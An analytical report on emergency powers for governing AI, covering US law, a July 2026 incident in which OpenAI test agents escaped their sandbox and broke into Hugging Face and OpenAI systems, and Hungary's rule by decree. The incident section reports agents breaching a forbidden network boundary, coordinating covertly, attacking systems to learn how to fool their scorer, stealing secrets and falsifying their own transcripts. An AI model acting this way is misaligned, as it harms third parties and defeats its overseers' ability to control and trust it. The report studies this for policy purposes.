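# The risk of executive overreach when emergency powers are used to govern AI

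## What emergency powers are and why AI raises the question

An emergency power is a legal power that the executive (a president, or a prime minister and cabinet) may use only in a crisis, or more freely in one, usually without prior approval from the legislature. Governments have used such powers to close banks, freeze foreign assets, keep people in their homes and put soldiers on the streets. The Roman Republic already had rules for emergency powers, but the suggestion that a government might need them against an artificial intelligence (AI) system is new. In September 2026 President Donald Trump said that existing laws already let the federal government rein in AI threats. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported experts' warning that nobody had tested the Cold War-era laws among them on the most advanced models.

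The main argument for emergency powers is that a legislature has to meet, debate and vote, and a flood or an invasion can do most of its damage before the vote. Horváth (2026), in *Government by Decree*, cites the legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg for the conventional view that only the executive has the information, decisiveness and speed that a crisis demands. Ginsburg and Versteeg partly refuted that view when they compared how countries responded to COVID-19, so it is safer to treat it as a presumption than as a finding.

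Another reason to write emergency rules down beforehand is to restrain the government. A government without such rules may improvise them, and a legislature can rewrite an ordinary statute in the middle of a panic. Constitutions are harder to change, so the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) study only constitutional provisions in *State of Emergency*, though they leave open whether those provisions work as intended. They report that nine out of ten constitutions have emergency provisions, that at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2019, and that 99 countries were in one at the same time in early May 2020.

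Emergency powers vary a good deal. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on constitutions, explains in *Emergency Powers in Constitutions* that a government may be able to suspend some rights (rarely all), set aside some checks on the central government and delay elections. An earlier article by Bjørnskov and Voigt, *The architecture of emergency constitutions*, also lists press censorship, warrantless house searches and domestic use of the army. Many constitutions let the head of state issue emergency decrees, which have the force of law and may override statutes.

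### Three legal forms

The most visible form of emergency power is the constitutional emergency regime, a separate set of rules that replaces part of the ordinary legal order while a certain kind of threat lasts. A formal declaration starts the emergency and makes the powers available. In *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions*, Horváth (2025) examined forty constitutions and found that only two, those of Bosnia and Herzegovina and Monaco, don't mention emergencies. Eleven more contain only short, vague references, while six, including Hungary's, have lengthy provisions. Hungary's government has used one regime, the "state of danger", to issue more than a thousand emergency decrees since 2020. Over a hundred of them had no discernible link to the pandemic or the war used to justify them.

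In other countries, emergency powers come from ordinary statutes and can be used only after a declaration. France's *état d'urgence* rests on an act of parliament, and the United States relies almost entirely on statutes. The US Constitution has no general emergency clause. *The Constitution and Emergencies* (2023), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, identifies only one clause that grants extraordinary power in a crisis, which lets Congress suspend habeas corpus (the right to have a court review a detention). Congress has instead passed hundreds of provisions that take effect only when someone declares an emergency. One of them, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), lets a president restrict dealings with foreign parties. Declarations are routine. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026) announced one in August over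 the security of the electricity grid, and presidents have renewed others for decades.

Urgent security powers do not require a declared emergency. The US Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring it to get a licence for a given export. The requirement applies only to that company and takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. According to the legal journal Just Security, this authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the department has used it fairly regularly against chip sales to China. On 12 June 2026, such a letter led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two of its models from every user. Much of the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets a US president direct and survey private industry for national defence, also works without a declared emergency.

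Some powers let the executive respond to an emergency without declaring one. Not everyone would call these emergency powers, and Heritage's analysis covers only powers that a declaration unlocks. But the practical effect is much the same, because the executive acts immediately and the legislature learns of it afterwards. Without a formal beginning, there may also be no formal end, and no date on which anyone has to defend the measure again. The distinction matters for AI because some of the relevant American laws require a declaration and others do not. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) looked for laws that could already reach advanced AI. Their most promising candidates included the DPA, the export-control rules and IEEPA, but they thought that a robust system of oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

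### Two errors

A power to stop something immediately can fail because nobody uses it or because somebody uses it wrongly. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) illustrates both failures with the red stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it. He died ten days later. But anyone can press the button, including people with no good reason to, and an unnecessary stop can injure riders.

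With AI, the error of inaction is to leave a dangerous system running, or to let a company build or release one, until the harm is done. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm, classified by two language models, and found no stop to the AI system in about eighty per cent of them. For informational, economic and societal harms, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority. For physical harms and for agentic systems (AI that takes actions by itself through software tools and accounts), it was mostly the technical means. An executive with sweeping legal powers could therefore still lack the means to carry out its own order.

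The opposite error is to give the executive powers that it then keeps or uses for other purposes, and the harm can go well beyond one needless shutdown. Bjørnskov and Voigt give the example of Rafael Trujillo, who took office in the Dominican Republic in 1930, used a hurricane as a pretext to seize bank accounts and impose martial law, and ruled for decades. After the failed coup of 2016, the Turkish president used a state of emergency to dismiss more than 100,000 public employees and to change the constitution in the presidency's favour. These cases are extreme, but Bjørnskov and Voigt also find more generally that countries take longer to return to normal when a declaration gives the executive more additional power. In 1952, Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court suspected a further problem, that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", because a leader who has them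 has a reason to find a crisis.

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that acting late can itself produce overreach, because a government that has not prepared is likely to regulate harshly or incompetently once it becomes alarmed. They want governments to build expertise and gather information now, while imposing few rules. They stop short of recommending a massive expansion of emergency authorities such as the Defense Production Act because, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), they see a significant risk that governments will assert control over AI development. The newsletter's author, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is warier still, and remarks that a motivated government can get far more power from an authority than its drafters imagined. This seems to me the weak point of any plan to prepare powers and hold them in reserve, because the drafters will not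 be the ones who use them.

### Why AI brings both to mind

In this report, compute means the chips, data centres and cloud services that companies use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time; the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes the "covered frontier models" of a 2026 US government framework in similar terms. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model.

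One worry is speed. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2025) points out that cyber operations can finish in milliseconds, well before any legislature or president could react. Another worry is that some harms may be permanent. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a consumer hard drive, and it is hard to prove that every copy has been deleted.

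AI hardware is also concentrated. A handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, Barnett writes, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so a government can find the places where it happens. This concentration makes an emergency order look feasible but also dangerous, since an official with power over a few companies has power over everybody who depends on them.

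A model that needed a giant cluster for training can run on a few chips afterwards, so the concentration of computing power has limits. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats shutdown as fairly straightforward while a system is inside data centres and much harder once it has spread to personal computers. Even inside data centres, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), there is no single plug to pull, because strong systems run across many machines.

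Rozenshtein's larger fear is that an AI emergency would never end. Wars and depressions eventually passed, which gave at least some reason for the emergency powers to lapse. If AI keeps giving attackers new means, the threat becomes permanent, and so does the justification for those powers. In his example, a foreign attack on the power grid is over in 48 hours, but the network surveillance that the president ordered stays in place. He expects such measures to be protected by judicial deference, the readiness of courts to accept the executive's judgement, especially on national security. His argument applies even without superintelligence, as long as officials can plausibly describe the threat as continuing. But it depends on AI continuing to favour attack over defence, which is far from certain.

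### Control of compute and control of information

Control of compute could mean banning training runs above a set size and moving large groups of chips into data centres that inspectors monitor. Barnett proposes such a regime under international agreement. Control could also mean stopping a shipment of chips to a particular buyer, or ordering that machines already running be switched off. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) set out who would have to act in a shutdown, from the developer and data centre operator to the network carriers and electricity company. They conclude that US officials could not currently cut the power fast enough by lawful means, and that backup generators might keep the site running anyway.

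Controls on information vary even more widely. A government might restrict research that makes AI more capable, and Barnett considers regular interviews with researchers as a way to enforce this. It might forbid a company to publish model weights. It might also censor reporting on the crisis, or pressure social media companies to suppress it, as Rozenshtein imagines a future White House doing. The first two measures have some connection to a dangerous model. Censorship mainly protects the government, but officials could justify all these measures on the same security grounds.

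Compute and information are hard to separate cleanly. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) makes this point using export law, which defines "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Under that definition, some of a model's answers might count as exports, in which case a rule about a product would also govern what people may learn from it.

### Six questions for every case

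In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains unclear who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Constitutional scholars ask similar questions about older emergency powers. The survey behind Constitute's *Emergency provisions*, part of a database of the world's constitutions, records who can declare an emergency, who approves it and on what grounds. Six questions of this kind apply to each case that follows.

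1. Who declares the emergency, or gives the order where no declaration is necessary? Under a US law of 1792 the president needed a judge's certificate before calling out the militia against an insurrection, and George Washington obtained one in 1794. Under most modern US statutes the president decides alone.
2. On what trigger? Some constitutions name an armed attack or a natural disaster. Denmark's refers to "an emergency" and leaves it there. For AI, the trigger could be actual harm, a test result or an official's suspicion.
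3. With what powers? An order to suspend one model is a different thing from authority to rule by decree.
4. For how long? A time limit is a date on which an emergency or a measure ends unless someone renews it. The 1792 law expired after two years.
5. Who can end it? *Permanent Emergency* observes that constitutions devote far more attention to how emergencies start than to how they must end. In the United States, Congress can end a president's emergency against the president's wishes only with enough votes to override a veto.
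6. What can courts and the public see? The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was secret, as the Harvard Law Review notes, until Bloomberg published it four days later. A judge who cannot see the evidence for an order has little to review except the government's assurance that the evidence exists.

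## How fast a government would have to act: the OpenAI agents' break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well some of its most advanced models could hack. It ran them as agents inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have had no open route to the internet. The agents found a route and, over a weekend, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, without any human telling them to. Investigators later reconstructed the episode almost to the minute, so readers can check the argument from speed against real dates and ask what a president with emergency powers could usefully have done.

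Most of the dates come from OpenAI's August technical report, and all times are UTC. The agent counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They did not examine how OpenAI responded to the break-in, so the company is the main source on its own conduct.

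### From the first warnings to the disclosure

OpenAI's agents installed software through a shared storage service called Artifactory, and in May some of them began leaving notes for one another there. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the notes and some of the internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later Artifactory crashed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

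Agents got back on the internet within a day through a different flaw. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. As far as METR could tell, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

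On Saturday 11 July, at 16:07, an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server. In under thirteen hours, the agents had administrative access to several of the company's server clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's own reconstruction, reports about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, 44 per cent of them on that Saturday. Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected signs of the intrusion, but nobody gave the alerts the priority they needed.

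Hugging Face ended the attack without outside orders. The last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after the company's security team had cut network access. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion two days earlier. The defenders' action may not fully explain why the attack ended, because METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July for reasons it could not establish.

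Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its network, and at 17:37 responders began to stop the tests. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public on 21 July.

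It is harder to say when any government learned of the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a report to law enforcement, so some agency had heard of it by 16 July. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which relays a Reuters investigation, adds that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI alerted it. (OpenAI said the Reuters account contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to specify them.) The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing one unnamed person, reported that OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before its announcement. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed by 23 July. As late as 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing.

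OpenAI did not discover that the agents were its own until 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Unless an intelligence agency had worked this out independently, no government could have known before then.

### When an order could have helped, and who would have received it

The best time for an order was between 27 June and 7 July, when an official would have had days to decide. A simple order could have told OpenAI, the obvious recipient, to keep ExploitGym switched off until somebody understood what the agents were doing. But no law required anyone to send the June alert to an official, and an official who had seen it would also have had to understand it better than OpenAI's own staff did. The company admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board.

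Existing reporting rules would probably not have helped. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. An official of that office told a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. If the break-in itself did not meet the threshold, the warnings before it surely did not either.

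The proposed AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that companies would have to report only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, and only when these happen outside structured testing. The July agents were taking a structured test when they escaped, so OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report the escape. The bill also provides for outside auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Ted Lieu's office. An auditor with access to the June alerts might have been more useful than the Secretary's power to order a shutdown.

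While the attack was under way, a government would have had no one it could sensibly give an order to. Hugging Face was already defending itself and needed no instruction, and nobody could name the attacker. Even on 16 July, Hugging Face did not know whether the agents ran on a commercial model with its safeguards removed or on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The agents passed their commands through ordinary public websites, including text-sharing services and Hugging Face's own datasets.

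An official determined to act that weekend would therefore have needed a very broad order, perhaps one suspending every model with strong hacking skills or blocking the websites involved. The less officials know about the source of a danger, the more companies an immediate order has to cover, so the demand for speed here leads directly to overreach. A broad order could also have hurt the defence. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Hugging Face first turned to Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards treated it as hacking. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could not have used under an emergency ban on open-weight or Chinese models.

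A government would have had another opportunity to act between 13 and 19 July, when the attack on Hugging Face was over but OpenAI was still running tests. On 19 July agents based on a different internal model found a signing key and other material left over from the earlier activity, regained administrator access and moved into OpenAI's own cloud systems. An order to suspend the tests would have prevented this, if anyone had known to issue it. OpenAI's server name turned up in Hugging Face's investigation, although it is unclear when. The two companies had been in contact since the 17th but had not made the connection, which an investigator with access to both sets of logs might have made.

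On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first stops. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of an underlying server. Only OpenAI's staff or an automatic cut-off could have acted quickly enough, and an order from Washington would have had to go through the same staff. OpenAI recorded the shutdown of all work with the model family on 23 July, but then found another version still running and shut it down on the 29th. A government could have helped during this longer shutdown by demanding proof that everything was off.

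This assumes that the company wants to stop, as OpenAI did once it understood what had happened. A developer that disputed the danger, or would lose a lot of money by stopping, might continue, and the legal power to compel it would then matter much more. Anthropic disputed the June 2026 order against two of its models but obeyed it.

### Missing authority, missing means, missing triggers

Perez's work can help show whether the July break-in was typical. He started with about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and had two language models from different laboratories code each one independently, using a protocol fixed in advance. When an incident could have been stopped but wasn't, the models recorded what was missing.

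His finding that nobody stopped the system in about eighty per cent of cases should be read with some caution. Two models that agree may share the same mistake, and whether a stop "would have been possible" is a judgement about something that never happened. The records may also leave out systems that somebody switched off before they did much harm, which would make the share too high.

The distinction between lacking the authority to stop a system and lacking the technical means is more useful here than the headline number. Suppose a city uses a program that wrongly cuts off people's benefits. Any technician can turn it off, but perhaps nobody outside the agency has the authority to order it. Authority was mostly what was missing for economic harms of this kind, so new powers could help, although the damage tends to build up slowly enough for a court or an ordinary regulator to deal with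 it. The need for emergency powers seems more urgent with agents, but there the technical means were usually missing, so a legal power alone is less likely to work.

The break-in fits neither pattern very well. On 27 June OpenAI had the right and the means to stop the test, but it had not settled what evidence should lead to a stop. Perez treats that question as a separate element of any power to stop, alongside what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it and whose knowledge counts.

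The law gives little guidance on these points. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may restart. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires a "stop" button or similar procedure for high-risk systems, but rarely specifies who should press it and when. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 recognises the risks of frontier models and agents but does not settle who may halt one.

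Perez wants companies to be able to stop an agent at every point where that is feasible. He also wants supervisors and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to the evidence, and a public authority to have emergency power to order infrastructure-level interruptions. Only the last is an emergency power, and it would have been of little use in July without the other two.

### Deference or rules fixed in advance

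In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), a response to the debates after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive during an emergency. In their view, every government trades liberty against security, and an emergency changes how much of one should be given up for the other. Officials will make mistakes, but judges and legislators are unlikely to make fewer, because they have less information and act more slowly. Precedents also help less when a threat is new. Posner and Vermeule doubt that panic makes officials' decisions systematically worse, or that emergency powers generally keep expanding without being rolled back. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that elections and public opinion restrain a president more than statutes do.

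Stephen Holmes, a political theorist and law professor, replied in *In Case of Emergency* (2009) that people who handle emergencies for a living still follow their rules when time is short. Hospital staff check a patient's identity and blood type before a transfusion, however urgent it is, because people under pressure make mistakes and this mistake can kill. They can do this quickly because someone worked out the protocol beforehand. Holmes also thought that an executive who never has to justify a decision is less likely to notice that it is wrong.

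Posner and Vermeule are right about part of the July timeline, since no judge or legislator could have contributed anything between 11 and 13 July. The two are also right that new threats do not fit old categories. OpenAI concedes that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing types of safety or security incident.

The case for deferring to the executive, however, depends on it knowing more than the institutions that defer to it, and in July the White House knew less than two private companies. If deference should go to whoever has the best information and can act fastest, it should go to the security teams at Hugging Face and OpenAI. But discretion worked poorly at OpenAI too, where staff could have stopped the test on 27 June and let it continue.

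The evidence was also less reliable than officials might have assumed. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and that about seven per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. METR had so much material that it used AI agents for much of the reading, and it describes them as often unreliable. Early accounts described a single system that had strayed from its task, and a fuller picture of hundreds of cooperating agents did not emerge until late August. A president who acted on the early accounts would have misunderstood what needed to be stopped. This is a reason to review an emergency order soon after it takes effect, even when nobody can review it beforehand.

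Holmes's account fits the timeline better. A simple rule such as "stop any test in which agents reach the internet without permission" would have applied in May, six weeks before the attack. OpenAI has since begun writing a protocol that ties particular warning signs to particular responses and specifies who may pause or end a run. Hugging Face changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

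It is easy to write the perfect rule after an incident, though. A hospital has seen thousands of transfusions, but nobody had seen an incident quite like this one. The agents also adapted, and had another route by 8 July after OpenAI blocked the ones it knew about on 5 and 6 July. Rules for AI will need frequent revision, and some will stop harmless tests. These are real drawbacks, but they don't favour leaving the decision to a president. Holmes's approach also wouldn't rule out a fast government order, since a statute could set out in advance which evidence permits one, who receives it and when it lapses.

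### The argument for preparing early

A break-in is over in days, but Barnett is concerned with a slower problem, that governments may decide to restrain AI and find they no longer can. *The Closing Window* lists fifteen ways this could happen, in four groups. Governments could lose track of AI chips. Limits on the size of training runs could stop working. Someone could build or release a catastrophically dangerous model. Or restraint could become politically impossible, for instance because society has come to depend on AI. Barnett classes five of the fifteen as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible.

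Progress in training methods is one of the five. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between three and sixty each year. A model that needs 10,000 chips to train today would need only ten in a little over six years at the slower rate, or in less than two years at the faster rate, even if the chips themselves did not improve. An inspector can find 10,000 chips in a data centre but has little hope of finding every group of ten. Barnett concludes that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably have to cover some research as well. That would become much harder if AI systems did the research, because there would be fewer human researchers to track and interview.

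Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so Barnett recommends caution and early action. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, which he wrote with two colleagues, includes a plan for a "last-minute wake-up", in which leaders respond only after AI has become very advanced and done substantial harm. Governments could track chip shipments now, with no technical obstacle. Other tools for such a response, such as chips that securely report their own location, lack even working prototypes, so declaring an emergency would not make them available.

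This is a good argument for preparation, but a weaker one for using emergency powers. If the window closes over years, a legislature has time to pass ordinary laws creating a chip register and an inspectorate, with debate and amendments. Emergency powers become the main option only if the legislature waits too long. Barnett expects early measures to cost relatively little today, but a system that tracks every large group of chips would outlast the government that built it, and a later government could use it for other purposes. *Technical Requirements* acknowledges that its measures would significantly expand governmental authority, but argues that regulating dangerous AI after its release would be much more invasive, if possible at all.

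The July incident lends some support to that answer. Once OpenAI had identified the model mainly responsible, it could lock down the weights, because it controlled the machines that held them. If the agents had run on an open-weight model, as Hugging Face at first thought possible, an order to shut it down would have had to reach everyone who had downloaded a copy.

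## Hungary's rule by decree, 2020 to 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face was over before any government could have used an emergency power against it. Hungary's government, by contrast, declared an emergency in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, against a danger that few people doubted, and was still issuing emergency decrees almost six years later. The case is useful because Hungarian law already contained most of the limits that lawyers recommend. It required a formal declaration, gave Parliament a say, tied the decrees to the danger that justified them and allowed a constitutional court to review the decrees.

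### From the pandemic to the war

Viktor Orbán's government declared a state of danger on 11 March 2020. This was one of six emergency regimes then in the constitution, called the Fundamental Law, and it covered natural disasters and industrial accidents. It let the government override acts of Parliament by decree.

An emergency decree lapsed after 15 days unless Parliament authorised the government to extend it. Ordinarily, ministers would have had to return to Parliament every couple of weeks to explain which decrees they still needed.

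On 30 March 2020 Parliament passed the Authorisation Act, which let the government extend all its emergency decrees, including ones it had not yet written, until the end of the state of danger without further approval from Parliament. The act had no end date, and the government alone decided when the state of danger ended, so it could in effect decide how long its powers lasted. The act also created a new speech offence. The legal scholar Gábor Halmai, whom Horváth cites, compared it to the 1933 German law that gave Hitler the power to legislate.

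By June that comparison looked exaggerated. The first wave of infections had subsided, and the government lifted the state of danger after a little over three months. It declared a new one in early November, when the second wave arrived. Most of the pandemic restrictions had gone by the beginning of 2022, but this second state of danger was still in force when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

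A war in a neighbouring country was not then a legal ground for declaring a state of danger, so the government used the emergency powers it already had for the pandemic. It issued 44 emergency decrees in the next three months, and Horváth judges that at least two-thirds of them clearly dealt with the war. Those decrees helped Ukrainian refugees find work and housing, for example, and restricted grain exports. He objects that Parliament had granted the powers for fighting an epidemic, and the government used them for something else because they were available. He doesn't question the measures themselves.

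In May 2022 Parliament amended the constitution so that an armed conflict or humanitarian catastrophe in a neighbouring country could justify a state of danger. The government declared one the same day. It overlapped with the pandemic emergency for a week before the latter ended. A further decree carried 37 pandemic decrees over into the new emergency and extended their references to the pandemic emergency to cover the war as well.

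The rules changed again on 1 November 2022. A declaration now lasted only 30 days unless Parliament authorised the government to extend it, but Parliament could do so any number of times, for up to 180 days each time.

The same reform loosened the limits on what decrees could do. The old disaster law had listed the measures the government could take in a state of danger, such as imposing curfews, evacuating people or putting companies under state supervision. The new law named broad fields, including "economic freedom and security of supply", plus anything else directly related to dealing with the emergency. According to an expert commentary that Horváth quotes, the list was dropped because each unexpected problem had forced lawmakers to improvise another addition. Anybody drafting emergency powers over AI would also have to choose between a list and broad categories, and a list written today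 would probably go out of date even faster than one written for floods.

From then on, the government always asked for the full 180-day extension and always got it. Horváth compared the last three authorising acts available to him and found that their texts and official reasons were almost identical. Each time, the stated reason was that the war's consequences in Hungary "have not changed in the recent period", with no explanation of why ordinary law could not deal with them after two or three years. Poland and the Baltic states, which the war affected more directly, had declared no comparable emergency.

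In October 2025, parliament voted 127 to 56 for the last extension, which ran until 13 May 2026. Telex's *Hungarian Parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Zsolt Semjén said it was needed to support people fleeing Ukraine. Yet the government had not classified Transcarpathia, the Ukrainian region next to Hungary, as affected by the war, so families from there had no right to state housing. Several became homeless in Hungary in 2024.

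### What the decrees were for

To show how typical strange decrees were, Horváth built a database of the 3,160 government decrees from the state-of-danger periods between 11 March 2020 and the end of 2024. Government decrees are a normal part of Hungarian law, so he first marked which ones were emergency decrees. He then recorded the subject of each, whether it came with official reasons, and whether it departed from an act of Parliament.

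About a third of the decrees, 1,081, were emergency decrees. Of these, 455 departed from statutes, with 769 departures from 224 different acts. The most affected were the Electricity Act, with 37 departures, and the Public Finance Act, with 30. Health laws appear only in the lower half of the list of most affected acts, which is surprising for a period that began with a pandemic.

Some of the figures favour the government. Emergency decrees outnumbered ordinary ones during the first wave of COVID-19, became less common as the pandemic faded, and rose again after the invasion of Ukraine. They made up 40 per cent of all government decrees in the last two months of 2022 but less than 20 per cent from April 2024. Horváth concludes that the government's use of these powers followed the severity of the crisis fairly closely. He also thinks it would be an overstatement to say that the government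 ruled by decree alone, because Parliament kept sitting and passing laws. But the government gave up none of its power as it used it less, and at the end of 2024 it could still override a statute overnight, as it could in March 2020.

The database can overstate or understate how much the government used its emergency powers. It counts a decree that moved a deadline the same as one that rewrote a tax. Some emergency decrees also set up a lasting exception to an act, and when the government later changed such a decree, the database did not count the change as a new departure.

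The count of more than a hundred apparently unrelated decrees is the least certain finding. Horváth did not sort all 1,081 by relevance, which he calls nearly impossible, partly because the law's categories are so broad that almost anything fits one of them. He found the hundred or so during earlier research, when he read them, sometimes several times, and could not see the connection. Another reader might classify some decrees differently, but few would immediately see how the war related to a tax cut for hop-on hop-off sightseeing buses, or to permission for a diocese to fell trees on its schools' building sites.

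Two of his examples show how the link could weaken and then disappear. In April 2020 the government created a special economic zone in Göd, a small town near Budapest where Samsung wanted to make a large investment that the local authorities opposed. The decree's stated aims were to stabilise the economy, protect more than 1,500 jobs and create more than 2,500. A justice ministry official said the government did not want to lose an investment of that size during the downturn. The argument has merit because the pandemic had caused the downturn. But if protecting jobs is enough to justify a decree, a government can settle almost any economic dispute that way for as long as the economy is weak. Parliament was sitting and could have passed an ordinary act about Göd, after a debate in which someone might have argued for the town.

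The other decree restricted teachers' right to strike. The government issued it in February 2022, citing the pandemic, and published its reasons, which it rarely did. It first complained that left-wing unions had not gone on strike in 2010, after an earlier government took a month's salary from teachers. It then mentioned, among other things, enforcing epidemic rules and the need to define minimum services during a strike. Horváth found no explanation of how limiting strikes would reduce the effects of the pandemic. A government might have argued, for example, that hospital staff could not work if their children's schools closed.

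He found published reasons for only ten of the 1,081 decrees. A rule made by the justice minister exempted emergency decrees from the usual duty to publish reasons, and the government did not have to consult the public either. Skipping these steps is defensible when a decree has to take effect immediately, but much less so for a tax change in the third year of an emergency. Without published reasons, it is also hard for anyone outside the government to check whether a decree has the required link to the emergency.

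Some decrees also helped the governing party. András Kristóf Kádár, co-chair of the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, gave Telex examples from the 2022 election campaign. One decree lifted the confidentiality of tax data so that the prime minister could write to parents who had received tax refunds. Another banned local referendums because of the pandemic, while the government's own national referendum went ahead.

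### The decree that ended lawsuits

In February 2026 the government used an emergency decree to end court cases against the state over the "solidarity contribution", which richer municipalities pay into the central budget to support poorer ones. The payment grew almost twentyfold between 2018 and 2026, according to Daily News Hungary's *The courts stand up to the unprecedented Orbán-decree*. Budapest, which the opposition governed, had gone to court over the contribution.

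According to the court papers in one of these cases, the municipality was due to pay a contribution of about 89.1 billion forints for 2025. It argued that this took all the state support it received for its compulsory duties and some of its own revenue. The State Treasury, the defendant, replied that the payment followed directly from the law, so a court had nothing to review.

Late on 3 February, less than ten weeks before a general election, the government ended the dispute with Decree 15/2026. The decree classed collection of the contribution as a technical part of carrying out the budget, so nobody could challenge it in an administrative court. It also ordered the courts to terminate every pending case about contributions for 2023 to 2025, with the state paying the costs. The Treasury answers to a government minister, so the government was in effect the defendant in the cases it ended.

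In the decree's preamble, the government argued that it had to enforce the payments consistently because the Constitutional Court had already found the contribution compatible with the constitution. But a lawful tax can still be collected unlawfully, and the Court had left some of the detailed legal questions to the ordinary courts.

Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) called the decree a severe blow to the rule of law. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Same Old, Same Old* (2026) described it as shocking but typical of what the state of danger had made possible since 2020. Reuters' *Hungary’s Orban orders tax lawsuit dropped* (2026) reported that the Budapest court would not comment on the case but said that, in general, the judge decides what happens in a pending case.

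When the Treasury asked the judges to terminate the case, they instead suspended it on 16 March and asked the Constitutional Court (Alkotmánybíróság) to annul the decree. The Court's later order, *III/986/2026* (2026), summarises their reasoning. The judges saw no relevant connection between the decree and the war in Ukraine, and thought its only apparent purpose was to protect the budget. They also objected that its effects would outlast the emergency. Unlike a curfew, the termination of a lawsuit remains in effect after the decree behind it lapses. An order to delete a model's weights would also have a permanent effect, even if the order had an end date.

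### The government's defence

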